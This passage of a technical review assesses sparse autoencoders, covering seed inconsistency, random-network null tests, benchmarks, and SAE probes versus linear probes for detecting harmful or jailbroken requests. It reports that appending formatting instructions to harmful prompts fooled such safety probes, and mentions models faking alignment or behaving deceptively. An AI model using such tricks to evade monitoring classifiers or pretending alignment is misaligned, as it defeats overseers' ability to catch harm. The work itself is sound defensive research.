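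The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" feature pointed only slightly in that direction, about a fifth as much as the main S feature, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the same information. Switching it off made the model much worse at giving the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the part of the feature that pointed toward "starts with S", switching off the rest had no significant effect.

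The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. The activation on "short" is p + c. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, so with λ = 0.1 the L1 penalty is 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2. An SAE can instead represent "short" with a single feature in the direction of p + c. Its strength is √2, and the penalty is 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.14. Both reconstructions are exact, provided that the second SAE's S feature is 0 on "short". A weight of −1 on c in that feature's encoder is enough, because p − c gives 1 on other S words and 0 on "short".

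Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. The gaps in Anthropic's Arabic feature may be a similar case. But absorption probably isn't the main reason that different seeds produce different features. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption increases with fewer active features and with longer training, and both of these also increase the overlap between seeds.

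### Is there one correct set of features?

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs don't find one correct set of features. Such a set would have to be unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further, which the paper calls canonical units.

They tested whether a smaller GPT-2 dictionary was complete by adding features from a larger one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the feature duplicated information already there. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary of 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Smaller dictionaries therefore omit some features altogether, which a change of scale doesn't explain.

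To see whether features have parts, the team trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Sparsity may again be the reason. Three colors and three shapes need only six features, but describing a blue square then takes two of them at once. A larger dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations and use only one at a time. Enlarging the dictionary may therefore produce more combinations instead of more basic parts.

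The second SAE captured only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts only partly describe the "Einstein" feature. The breakdown also doesn't show that GPT-2 itself builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. Leask and colleagues studied two language models, using dictionaries smaller than Anthropic's, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

SAEs can disagree even when a correct answer exists, so their disagreement can't settle that question. Song and colleagues generated artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. Each SAE matched the known features well, scoring 0.95, but two SAEs matched each other at only 0.77 because they filled the spare latents differently. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested several SAE designs on the artificial features now included in SAELens, some of which fire only when a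 more general one does. No design recovered the features perfectly, and one improved its reconstruction by using the overlap between directions, without learning the correct features.

### Usefulness and consistency

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. Leask and colleagues likewise advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task. A feature can be useful if it tracks a concept and changing it has the expected effect, even if another run would have divided the same activations differently.

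Song and colleagues reply that such a dictionary is still more useful when its features are stable across runs. Otherwise researchers have to label the features again after every run, and any circuit described in terms of those features is hard to confirm. Song and colleagues want consistency to be a standard measure of an SAE's quality and a goal of SAE design. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also recommends reporting consistency alongside reconstruction loss.

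Some methods are designed to make features more consistent across runs. One trains two SAEs at the same time and pushes them to agree, though Song and colleagues object that this doesn't address the cause of the inconsistency. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it captured almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had more stable features.

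Consistency alone would be a poor goal, because the ReLU SAEs in the GPT-2 comparison were the most stable but captured the least. Consistency can also have a trivial cause. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope SAE had started from the same seed, so two of those dictionaries may resemble each other partly for that reason. Nanda's rare features also shared a direction across seeds, but that direction represented no concept.

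### Looking for one named feature

If a single new SAE lacks a feature that Anthropic described, that is weak evidence about whether the language model represents the concept. A feature that appears in at most 5% of runs has at least a 60% chance of being absent from ten new runs in a row (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A feature that appears in 95% of runs would be surprising to miss twice in a row. Anthropic's Arabic feature had a close counterpart in the second model, so its absence from several dictionaries of a similar model trained on the same text would be informative. The same caution applies to features that fail. The coffee and coffin features in Llama came from one public set of SAEs, and a set trained with another seed might not contain them.

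Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, but a single run may be enough to estimate which features are stable. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds. At 64 active features per token, 64% of the features recurred in all three runs, but at 256 only 3% did. Six simple statistics from a single run ranked a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Features with closer neighbors were more stable, which surprised the researchers.

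Accidental matches might be more likely in a crowded region, so Lim and colleagues also checked when the matched features fired. Across seeds, the matched features' activations had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of the second-best matches were almost uncorrelated. The predictor also worked on larger Pythia models and, after the researchers rescaled the statistics, on GPT-2 Small.

If a named feature doesn't appear under its expected label, the concept may still be present in the dictionary. Several narrower features may split the concept, or a general feature may miss some cases that more specific features cover. A researcher can check by running text that contains the concept through the model and testing the active features both individually and together. For Sonnet, only Anthropic can retrain the SAE with a new seed and see whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature appears again.

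## Would an autoencoder that learned little pass the same tests?

A high score is evidence that an SAE learned much only if an SAE that had learned little would have scored lower. Researchers can check this with a null test, which runs the same evaluation on a case where there is nothing to find or where the SAE could not have found what is there. If the null case scores 0.88 and the real one 0.90, a score of about 0.9 is likely whether or not the SAE learned anything.

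Two kinds of null test bear on Anthropic's results. In the first, researchers train an ordinary SAE on a language model with randomised weights. Because that model has learned nothing, any features must come from the text, the architecture or the SAE. In the second, researchers keep the trained language model but fix part of the SAE at random values, to see how much of the score depends on what the SAE learned.

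### Random transformers

Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2023, using a model with shuffled weights as a control. The shuffled model's features scored higher than the real model's on activity prediction. But apart from the single-token features, they fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as LaTeX or code, and Bricken and colleagues could not find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

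Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the control to deeper models. They first released the paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They compared trained Pythia models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with three random versions of each. The first had the weights from before training. The second had new random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained matrix. The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model. As a control, they also fed the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that the activations held no information about the text.

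They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream and sampled 100 features from each. Llama 3.1 70B described each feature, then judged whether the tokens marked in a passage fitted the description. The score is the chance that Llama ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with random input stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the random models' activations about as well as the trained model's. In the smallest models, the trained version had a clearer advantage. Heap and colleagues say that Anthropic's automated scores had likewise separated trained from random one-layer models, but only Anthropic's output token test did so, not its activity prediction test.

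A simple measure of how many tokens a feature responds to did separate the models. If p_i is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. High entropy isn't enough by itself, because the control with random input had consistently high entropy and its features meant nothing. A feature is evidence of more than token detection only if it has a good description and fires on many different tokens.

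### Why a random network still yields features

A random network can keep structure that was already in the text. The three concepts from the two-neuron example in the first section have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). If an untrained layer turns every activation (a, b) into (2a + b, b), the directions become (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−2, −0.8). Each concept still has its own direction and is as rare as before, so an SAE could find all three.

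Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested small random networks on artificial data. They found that a random network can preserve sparsity already in its input and can also make the input look sparser. An SAE could reconstruct the network's output almost as sparsely when the input was unstructured noise as when it contained real features. Heap and colleagues did not determine which effect explains the results for Pythia.

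One defence of SAEs is that an SAE trained on a random transformer may correctly describe the little that the network does. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility and do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. They mention an earlier study of chess, where SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. Sparsity in the input is less help in finding concepts in chess than in language, because a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

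### Freezing parts of the SAE

The random transformers leave open whether SAEs find the right features in a trained model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed this by restricting what an SAE could learn. They built three kinds of restricted SAE:

- With a frozen decoder, each feature keeps a random direction, and the SAE learns only when to use it.
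- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- With a frozen encoder, each feature detects a fixed random direction. The SAE learns how strong the signal must be for the feature to fire, and what the feature adds to the reconstruction.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. The probing test picks the one or five features that best separate texts with a concept from texts without it, then trains a classifier on them. The editing test tries to change one fact without changing others. For example, the researchers replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving the others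 alone. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features per token, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Variance captured | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 84.9% | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 72.3% | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, directions matched to the activations | 57.0% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 0.554 |
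| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 43.0% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 73.1% | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their results as 0.87 for restricted SAEs against 0.90 for fully trained ones on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Each restricted score comes from whichever kind did best on that test, and no single kind matched full training on all three. The frozen-decoder SAE did best at probing but was far behind on editing, while the soft-frozen one did best at editing but was behind on probing.

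The probing result is still a problem for SAEs because the best frozen decoder achieved 87% of the fully trained SAE's gain over guessing, which scores 50%. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will follow almost any concept by chance. The same caution applies to OpenAI's comparison of its features with single entries of the residual stream.

In the interpretability test, GPT-4o mini described 200 random features of each SAE and used each description to predict which of 100 passages made that feature fire. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The encoder determines when a feature fires, so readable features seem to depend more on learning what to detect than on learning exact decoder directions.

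### How random are the frozen SAEs?

The soft-frozen decoder still has room to learn. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and u any direction at right angles to it, both of length one. The direction 0.8r + 0.6u has a similarity of 0.8 to r, which satisfies the limit, and 0.6 to u. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen feature has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given true feature. That is correct for an arbitrary direction, but a feature can get much closer than chance without reaching 0.8.

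Their further experiments partly fit this objection. When they raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681, and with fixed random directions it was 0.562. Editing therefore benefits from letting the directions move. Probing with one feature does not seem to benefit, since it scored 65.9% with the limit at 0.8, 63.7% at 0.95 and 66.9% with fixed directions.

The best frozen decoder for probing also contained some information about Gemma's activations. Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions at random but gave them the same overall pattern of variation as the activations. They then trained its encoder on those activations without restriction.

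Full training was significantly better in 41 of 60 probing and editing comparisons across two SAE designs and three model layers. The other 19 don't establish equality, because three seeds per SAE can miss a real difference. The editing results for layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B are also weak evidence, because even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, with full marks for preserving the other facts and none for changing the target. A tie at that level mostly means that the edits failed for every SAE.

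Korznikov and colleagues say their work criticizes the evaluation methods and is not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train the restricted versions and report the gap between them on each test.

### Tests with known answers

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features appeared in about 6% of samples and others in as few as 1 in 300,000. The SAEs had the right number of features, and all captured about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. (A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the activation using only the first part of its dictionary.) SAEs that capture the same share of variance can therefore differ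 widely in how many true features they recover.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made SynthSAEBench less artificial by letting features occur together or depend on one another. They packed 16,384 features into 768 dimensions and gave the SAEs only 4,096, because dictionaries for real models are probably too small as well. The benchmark treats each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature whose direction is closest, and scores it by

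F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is specificity and R is sensitivity, in the same senses as for Anthropic's Arabic feature. The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, averaged about 0.88. Allowing more active features per token raised R but lowered P. Linear probes trained with the correct answers averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was recoverable.

The F1 of 0.88 and the recovery rate of 7% to 9% measure different things. SynthSAEBench measures how well an SAE's features work as detectors. Korznikov and colleagues measured what share of the true features an SAE had found, in a more crowded space with much rarer features. An SAE can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, which fits Anthropic's own estimate that it had found only a small part of Sonnet's features.

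The design that improved its reconstruction without learning the correct features selects features one at a time, subtracting each from the activation before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same number of features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved, but the features it learned matched the correct ones less well. In this case, choosing a dictionary by its reconstruction score would lead to the wrong choice.

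Some concepts in a language model may not correspond to single directions, but that can't explain the SAEs' errors on the benchmark, where every concept corresponds to one by design.

### Matching a direction and detecting a feature

Researchers often count a true feature as recovered if some SAE feature has nearly the same decoder direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether such a feature also functions as it should. Bal trained a small network like those in *Toy Models of Superposition* to represent 32 concepts in eight dimensions, and it represented 22 of them well. Bal then trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one, matched each concept to the SAE feature with the closest direction, and presented the concepts one at a time.

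In the first run, 17 of the 22 matched features in the poor SAE never fired for their concept, compared with 2 of 22 in the good one. Only one of those 17 passed the recovery bar of 0.90, so the abstract is wrong to say that up to 77% of features "passing a standard recovery bar" were inactive. The 77% is 17 out of all 22 matches. A second run with stricter control of the computation gives fairer figures. Among the matched features that passed the bar in that run, 3 of 18 never fired in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 never fired in the good one.

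The good SAE fails because Bal's matching of features to concepts ignores the sign, as is common. Suppose the network stores one concept along (1, 0) and another along (−1, 0), and the SAE has one feature with the direction (1, 0). This feature matches both concepts perfectly. But when the second concept appears, the encoder computes −1 and ReLU turns it into zero, so the feature is inactive and removing it changes nothing. A researcher can still steer toward the second concept by subtracting the feature's direction, and in Bal's tests this worked very well.

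The matching rule is partly responsible for these cases, since keeping the sign would have exposed them immediately. They still show that a feature that steers a model successfully may not reliably detect the concept. Using a feature for monitoring requires checking that it fires when the concept is present, and using it for steering requires a separate test of its effect on the output.

Bal also ran the audit on one of Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts defined by short sets of prompts. Only seven concepts had a matching feature, even with the matching threshold lowered to 0.5. One of those seven features never fired, and the exact 95% confidence interval for that share of matched features is 0.4% to 58%. Removing a matched feature typically affected its own concept's words only 1.6 times as much as other concepts' words, compared with about 134 times in the good toy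 SAE. Bal estimated each concept's direction from only 16 prompts, so some of these matches may be wrong.

### What remains of Anthropic's evidence

Reconstruction scores are now weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. They still measure how much of the activation a dictionary reconstructs, and fully trained SAEs scored higher than every restricted SAE. Automated activity prediction is even weaker evidence, because it had already failed Anthropic's own control and failed again in larger random models.

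Anthropic's human ratings are stronger evidence. They favored the real model over the shuffled one, and part of the score depended on whether a feature's effect on the output fitted its interpretation. But Korznikov and colleagues did not repeat the ratings for restricted SAEs. They read examples only for the features with the highest automated scores.

The finding that features recur in a second model needs a similar control. A feature that fires on a single token should recur in almost any model that reads the same text, trained or not. Recurrence is better evidence when the feature can't be reduced to a list of tokens, such as the feature for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

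Tests of what a feature does to the output, such as removing the Arabic feature, are the strongest evidence left. Removing that feature makes the model predict Arabic less well, so the model itself must be using the direction, and the text alone can't explain the result. The editing results don't undermine this argument, because that test uses a trained procedure to select which features to change together. It doesn't check whether one feature has the effect its label predicts. A more direct null test, which none of these studies ran, would be to steer with labelled features from a fully trained SAE and from one with a frozen decoder, and compare how often the output matches the label.

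Anthropic reported features in Sonnet for bugs in code and for single concepts across several languages. These features are also hard to explain by random weights, which mostly yield token detectors. They are weaker evidence that the SAE found the units Sonnet uses. One restricted SAE for Gemma also had a feature for words expressing kindness and positive traits. Its readable label suggests that Gemma represents something like this, but the SAE was not free to learn the best direction for it.

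## Are sparse autoencoders more useful than simpler methods?

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a real language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's features against one. Several groups instead compared SAEs with existing methods on practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wanted a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually serve ambitious purposes, such as detecting when a model is only pretending to be aligned, they should already make something new possible.

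A practical task is a stronger test than hand-picked examples, such as Anthropic's first steering demonstrations, which don't show how often other attempts would have failed or whether a simpler method would have worked as well. In a practical task, the researcher fixes the question beforehand, counts the failures and gives the same data to a simpler method, the baseline, which also has to be a good one. AxBench made this kind of comparison for steering, and prompting worked best. Most of the other comparisons concern probing, which uses a model's activations to detect something, such as a harmful request.

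### Two kinds of probe

A linear probe takes an activation x and computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researcher supplies labelled examples, and training finds the weights w and the offset b that best separate them. In Gemma 2 9B an activation has 3,584 entries, so training has to set 3,585 numbers.

An SAE probe first passes x through the SAE's encoder and then uses only k of the features. To choose them, the researcher compares each feature's average strength on the two groups of training examples. A feature that averages 3.0 on harmful requests and 0.5 on harmless ones has a difference of 2.5. The k features with the largest differences go into the probe:

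p = σ(w₁f₁ + … + w_k f_k + b)

With k = 16, training fits only 17 numbers. The SAE probe can't use anything the SAE failed to capture, so a linear probe should do better when there is plenty of training data and the test examples resemble it. Researchers hoped that SAE probes would do better on unfamiliar text. Suppose many of the harmless requests in the training data are questions and none of the harmful ones are. A linear probe can blend a little of the direction for question marks into w, and nobody will notice until it classifies a harmful question as harmless. An SAE probe uses only a few features, so it is less likely to pick up this kind of accidental pattern. If it does rely on a question-mark feature, someone can identify the feature by its label and remove it.

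Researchers score both kinds of probe by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

### Anthropic's bioweapons classifier

Anthropic reported a small advantage for SAE probes in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) trained probes on synthetic prompts to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons, then tested them on several other sets. Probes that used each feature's highest activation across the prompt did as well as probes on raw activations on the synthetic sets, or slightly better. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the raw-activation probes did slightly better on the "human" test set.

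The clearest gain came on prompts that the team had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, where the SAE probe scored 0.96 and the linear probe 0.90. This fits Anthropic's earlier report of features that respond to one concept in many languages. But the SAE was trained on a mix heavily weighted toward biology, so a general-purpose SAE might not have done as well. The result also comes from only one subject and has no margins of error. The team asked readers to treat it like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting, and wrote that raw activations may be preferable where accuracy matters most.

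### Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the idea much more widely in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, and whether a tweet expresses happiness. They probed the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the baselines did best, using Gemma Scope dictionaries. They replicated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

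Kantamneni and colleagues' "quiver of arrows" test measures the value of SAE probes to an engineer who already has other methods. The engineer starts with five methods: a linear probe, a linear probe on the principal components, a nearest-neighbour classifier, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each dataset, the engineer picks the method that scores best on validation examples and measures its AUC on separate test examples. The engineer then repeats the procedure with SAE probes added to the choices. The value of the SAE probes is the change in test AUC.

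Adding SAE probes to the methods an engineer can choose from can lower the test score. If an SAE probe scores 0.91 on the validation examples and a linear probe scores 0.90, the engineer picks the SAE probe. If the SAE probe then scores 0.88 on the test examples and the linear probe 0.90, the result is 0.02 lower than it would have been without the SAE option. Something like this happened with plentiful, balanced data, where the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and the average score fell slightly.

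The researchers had expected that result, and designed four harder conditions in which SAE probes might help:

| Condition | What the researchers changed | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | Positive examples made up 5% to 95% of the data | Toolkit with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Linear probe and one SAE probe |
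| Shifted data | Eight test sets that differed from the training text, for example in language | Linear probe and one SAE probe |

In the last two conditions, validation results predict test results poorly, because the validation examples also have wrong labels or come from the same kind of text as the training data. The researchers therefore compared two fixed probes directly.

SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in the first three conditions at any severity the researchers tested, even though the procedure picked them for up to 40 datasets. The linear probe generalised better than the SAE probe on shifted data, where SAEs had seemed most likely to help.

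In one of the shifted tasks, an SAE probe had to detect the phrase "living room". One feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the text into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature doesn't fire on the French phrase at all. They also removed features that OpenAI's o1 model judged irrelevant to the task. This raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the shifted datasets, much less than the shift had lowered it. So the main problem was that relevant features stopped working on the new text.

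This is the opposite of Anthropic's result with translated prompts, but both results can be right. Lieberum and colleagues had suspected that Gemma Scope was weaker in other languages because its training text was mostly English, so the French failure may be due more to this dictionary than to SAEs in general. Outside researchers who download Gemma Scope are still using this same dictionary, though.

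### Why Anthropic's advantage did not come back

SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of the datasets. Anthropic's dataset may be one of the rare ones that suit SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check this without access to it. They found a second explanation in how Anthropic combined the tokens of a prompt. Anthropic took the maximum of each feature over all tokens and, for the baseline, the maximum of each activation entry.

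The two-neuron model from the first section shows why this is unfair to the baseline. One token carries the first concept at strength 2 and has the activation (2, 0). Another carries the third concept at strength 5 and has the activation (−3, −4). Taking the highest value of each entry gives (2, 0), which loses the third concept. The SAE's strengths for the two tokens are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5), and their highest values are (2, 0, 5), which keeps both concepts.

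Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline that learns which tokens to look at. It computes

score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), with a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q)

where x_t is the activation on token t. Training finds two directions, q to decide how much each token counts and v to detect the concept. If both equal the third concept's direction, (−0.6, −0.8), the second token gets more than 99% of the weight and the score is about 5, so the concept survives.

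On 60 datasets, SAE probes that used the maximum over tokens beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time. Adding the new baseline to the comparison reduced that to 8.7%.

Kantamneni and Engels had themselves been misled by weak comparisons. A few months earlier they had reported, from about 60 datasets, that SAE probes were a useful addition to the toolkit, with advantages when data were scarce or labels wrong. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), they write that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and explain why they changed their minds. On very noisy data, they had chosen the better of the two methods after seeing the test scores. If two equally good probes happen to score 0.79 and 0.82 on a test, choosing afterwards gives 0.82, but a real user has to choose beforehand. When they chose by validation score, they could not reliably pick the better method, and the apparent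 gain was probably luck.

They don't regard the study as a verdict on SAEs in general. They mention Gallifant and colleagues (2025), who found that SAE probes beat baselines on safety datasets after several modifications, though only against baselines that used a single token. They also concede that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

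Smith and colleagues published their results in March 2025. They wanted a probe that could detect prompts in which the user intends harm, including prompts disguised by a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model ignore its safety training. The probe had to give the right answer even when the jailbreak succeeded.

They trained on harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They added four jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, such as by asking only how many words the text contained. The unfamiliar test set came from different collections and used two other jailbreaks and two other ways of making harmful-looking prompts harmless, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 unfamiliar test examples.

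A linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The best single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't separate even the training examples. Using five or more features closed most of the gap. With about 20, an SAE probe was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but still distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted that the linear probe's score would drop more on unfamiliar prompts.

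The team then tried to improve the SAEs. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had not been trained on its conversations, so they might have lacked features for this task. The team trained new SAEs from scratch on conversations and also fine-tuned the existing ones. Both helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed roughly half the gap. Restarting some features before fine-tuning, or adding the probe's prompts to the training mix, made no significant difference.

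Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction left out information in the activation that evidently mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the activation scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. With a fine-tuned SAE, the drop on unfamiliar prompts was still 0.039.

This doesn't explain why small sets of features did even worse. Smith and colleagues considered three possible reasons and guess that several contributed. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, since it depends on the judgment of whoever wrote the labels. The model may represent the concept simply, but the SAE may have learned it badly. The dictionary may also describe misleading cues just as well as relevant ones, in which case choosing a few features gives no protection against the misleading ones.

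The linear probe baseline scored 0.999, so an SAE probe could at best have tied it. The baseline also benefited from the SAEs. While inspecting SAE features, the team found that one of the best at separating the two collections fired on question marks, because only Alpaca contained questions. They cleaned up this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned them too.

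The study is also not independent of the one on 113 datasets. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and both used Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. But the same two people had developed gated and JumpReLU SAEs, so they had reason to want SAEs to do well. Apollo Research, a separate organisation, also found that linear probes detected deceptive behavior better than SAE probes did.

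### The decision to deprioritise SAEs

Smith and colleagues write that their probing results alone would not have changed the team's plans. But Kantamneni and colleagues, AxBench and a study of removing dangerous knowledge from models had all reported unfavorable results for SAEs, and most of the clear successes concerned narrow or contrived tasks. In one, switching off SAE features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. Smith and colleagues think regular expressions are the kind of simple concept that SAEs capture easily. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, good uses should be easier to find.

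The team therefore gave lower priority to basic research on SAEs. It judged that SAEs and related tools such as transcoders were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. It said it would still use them to investigate puzzling model behavior. It advised researchers still working on SAEs to study what they get wrong on practical tasks and to spend much less effort on improving reconstruction.

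### Does better reconstruction bring better results?

That advice conflicts with most design work since 2023, which aimed at better reconstruction from fewer active features. *SAEBench* (2025) tests whether such improvements carry over to other uses. Besides reconstruction, it covers probing with a few features, automated interpretability, feature absorption, unlearning, removing misleading cues from a classifier, and editing one fact without changing others. On most of the practical tasks, newer designs did not consistently do better, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*.

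Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on probing, from the ReLU SAE of 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024. Each SAE had 16,000 features and was trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the spread among SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their restricted SAEs were much worse at reconstruction but only a little worse at probing.

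Sparsity makes features readable, but among the Gemma Scope dictionaries, those with more active features per token gave better probes. Dictionary size hardly mattered. Someone who picks the sparsest dictionary to understand the model may therefore be picking the worst one for detection.

Reconstruction is still a sensible minimum requirement, but a poor way to rank SAEs that meet it. Smith and colleagues found Matryoshka SAEs more encouraging, because a fairly small change to the loss seems to have reduced feature absorption substantially.

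### Finding concepts nobody was looking for

SAEs may be better suited to discovering things nobody thought to look for than to detecting known ones, because they are trained without labels. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what someone already suspects.

A reader of the *Takeaways* post argued that even an ideal SAE, with one accurate feature for every concept the model represents, could lose the test on 113 datasets. The researchers probed a single layer, and the model might represent some of the concepts only in other layers. It might not represent other concepts, such as whether one sentence follows from another, as a direction in any layer. A complicated concept might also combine a larger number of basic features than the SAE probe is allowed to use. In each case, a linear probe can still do well by adding up many weakly related signals. An ideal SAE would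 still be very valuable for working out how a model reaches its answers, so a poor result on this test is weak evidence about its value for that purpose.

Another participant in the discussion accepted most of this but thought that if SAEs describe the model's own concepts faithfully, and these are not the concepts people want to detect, then SAEs are much less useful in practice. This participant wanted to see practical tasks that only good circuit discovery makes possible. The point about layers is easier to settle, because one could rerun the toolkit test on a range of layers. The participant agreed that this might favour SAEs a little but doubted that it would change much.

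Some evidence supports the discovery argument. In Anthropic's bioweapons study, the SAE probe relied on a feature for academic formatting instructions, such as a request for 2,000 words with headers in italics. In the training data, such instructions appeared mostly in harmless prompts. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues added each of three such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, and both the SAE probe and the linear probe classified almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. The SAE had therefore revealed a flaw in the linear probe, which does not use an SAE. When the team looked for a weakness in the same way using single entries of the activations, they found phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which fooled the probes far less often.

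Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature disagreed with many of the labels and often seemed to be right. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of them, and the models' majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those mislabelled sentences, the feature did better than a linear probe. In another dataset, a feature for full stops separated ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, because ChatGPT's passages ended with a full stop more often.

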